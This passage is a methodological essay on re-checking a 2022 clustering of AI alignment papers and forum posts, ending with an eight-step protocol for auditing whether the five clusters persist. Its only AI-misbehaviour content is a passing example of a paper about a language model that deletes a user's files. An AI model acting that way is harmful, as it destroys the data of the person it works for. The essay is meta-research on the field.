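New vocabulary can also change the clusters themselves. If papers on language models begin to use "reward" and "policy" because developers now train these models by reinforcement learning, the clustering method places those papers closer to the robot papers, and two groups that were separate in 2022 may merge. A cluster can split when a technique with its own terms, such as jailbreaking, attracts enough papers to form a separate group.

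Switching to a newer embedding model for the later texts makes it harder to compare clusters across years, because every old text also gets a new embedding, and a change caused by the new model looks like a change in the field. Embedding the old texts with both models would separate the two effects.

The sizes of subjects also change. Among papers at machine-learning and AI ethics conferences, *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. The 2020 figure is fragile because it appears to represent only six papers out of 34, and the paper warns that shares are unstable in years with fewer than 50. The percentages also exclude forum posts. Still, if the rest of the literature grows much faster than theory does, k-means with five clusters may eventually stop giving foundations its own cluster, even if theorists write as much as before.

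### Can "tool alignment" still hold language-model work?

Kirchner and colleagues used large language models as their main example of tool alignment, but models trained with reinforcement learning to act as agents fit their definition of agent alignment better.

But the clustering algorithm never used these definitions. It grouped texts by the numbers SPECTER produced for them, and a paper about a language model that deletes a user's files will probably still contain many words from the old tool cluster, such as "language", "task" and "benchmark", though it may also contain words from the agent cluster, such as "environment", "action" and "policy". So the tool cluster could probably still hold much of the research on language models, but its name would be wrong for a growing share of its contents.

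An analyst could check whether the 2022 boundary between tool alignment and agent alignment still holds by embedding recent papers on language-model agents with SPECTER and measuring which cluster's 2022 centre each paper is closer to. If nearly all of them fall on one side, the boundary still holds and only the cluster names need to change. If they divide about evenly, the boundary splits a single subject, and the two clusters no longer describe the field. An even split seems more likely for papers on training such agents than for papers that only test them, because training papers share more vocabulary with reinforcement learning.

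### Updates since 2022

Kirchner and colleagues expected descriptions of such a fast-growing field to become inaccurate soon, and planned to "publish regular updates" to their analysis. No updated analysis seems to have appeared, although volunteers continued the dataset for a while.

No one seems to have repeated the 2022 clustering on Alignment Forum posts from later years and compared the result with the original five groups. Brooks's clusters cover a different forum. *From Paperclips to Bombs* traces only how discussion of AI risk changed on LessWrong, a broader site, after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The 2022 team published its data and the code for collecting them but offered the analysis code only on request, which made the clustering harder to repeat than it needed to be.

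### A protocol for a stability audit

The following steps would show which of the five clusters persist. Most of the work is in preparing the texts.

1. **Fix the documents.** Ask the 2022 team for the exact list of 3,201 documents and their cluster numbers. If the list no longer exists, use the 2,138 posts and 707 papers in the published version and treat the five clusters as something to reconstruct. Remove duplicates and save an identifier for each document.

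2. **Set the pass mark first.** Decide before running anything what counts as persistence. A reasonable rule is that a cluster passes if its median Jaccard index with its closest match is at least 0.75. At 0.5, two clusters of 600 documents share only 400. The exact mark matters less than choosing it in advance.

3. **Change the random start.** Run k-means 100 times with five clusters and a single start each time. Calculate the adjusted Rand index for all 4,950 pairs of runs, and report the median and the lowest scores as well as the Jaccard index for each cluster.

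4. **Change the settings.** Repeat the analysis with every *k* from 2 to 12, with random samples of 80% of the documents, and with two paragraphs and then five paragraphs of each post. Compare results only on documents that both runs include.

5. **Run the same steps on data without groups.** Generate 3,201 random points with the same average and the same spread in each direction as the real embeddings, but in a single bell-shaped cloud. If the cloud is much longer in one direction than in the others, k-means may cut it in nearly the same places every time, and then a high score for the real data is no evidence of subfields.

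6. **Change the method.** Use a newer embedding model, a topic model, BERTopic and, for the documents that have references, citation clustering. Report how many documents each method leaves out and from which 2022 cluster they come. Then list the sets of documents that all the methods keep together, as Velden and colleagues did. These sets are the best candidates for the cores of subfields.

7. **Change the year.** Add the posts and papers that have appeared since March 2022, collected by the same rules. Cluster everything up to the end of 2021, 2023 and 2025 in turn, with the same embedding model throughout, and then repeat this with the newer one. For each old cluster, record what share of its documents went to each new cluster, and what share of each new cluster's old documents came from it.

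8. **Publish the assignments.** Release the code, the seeds and the cluster of every document in every run, so that the next analyst can compare documents and not only names.
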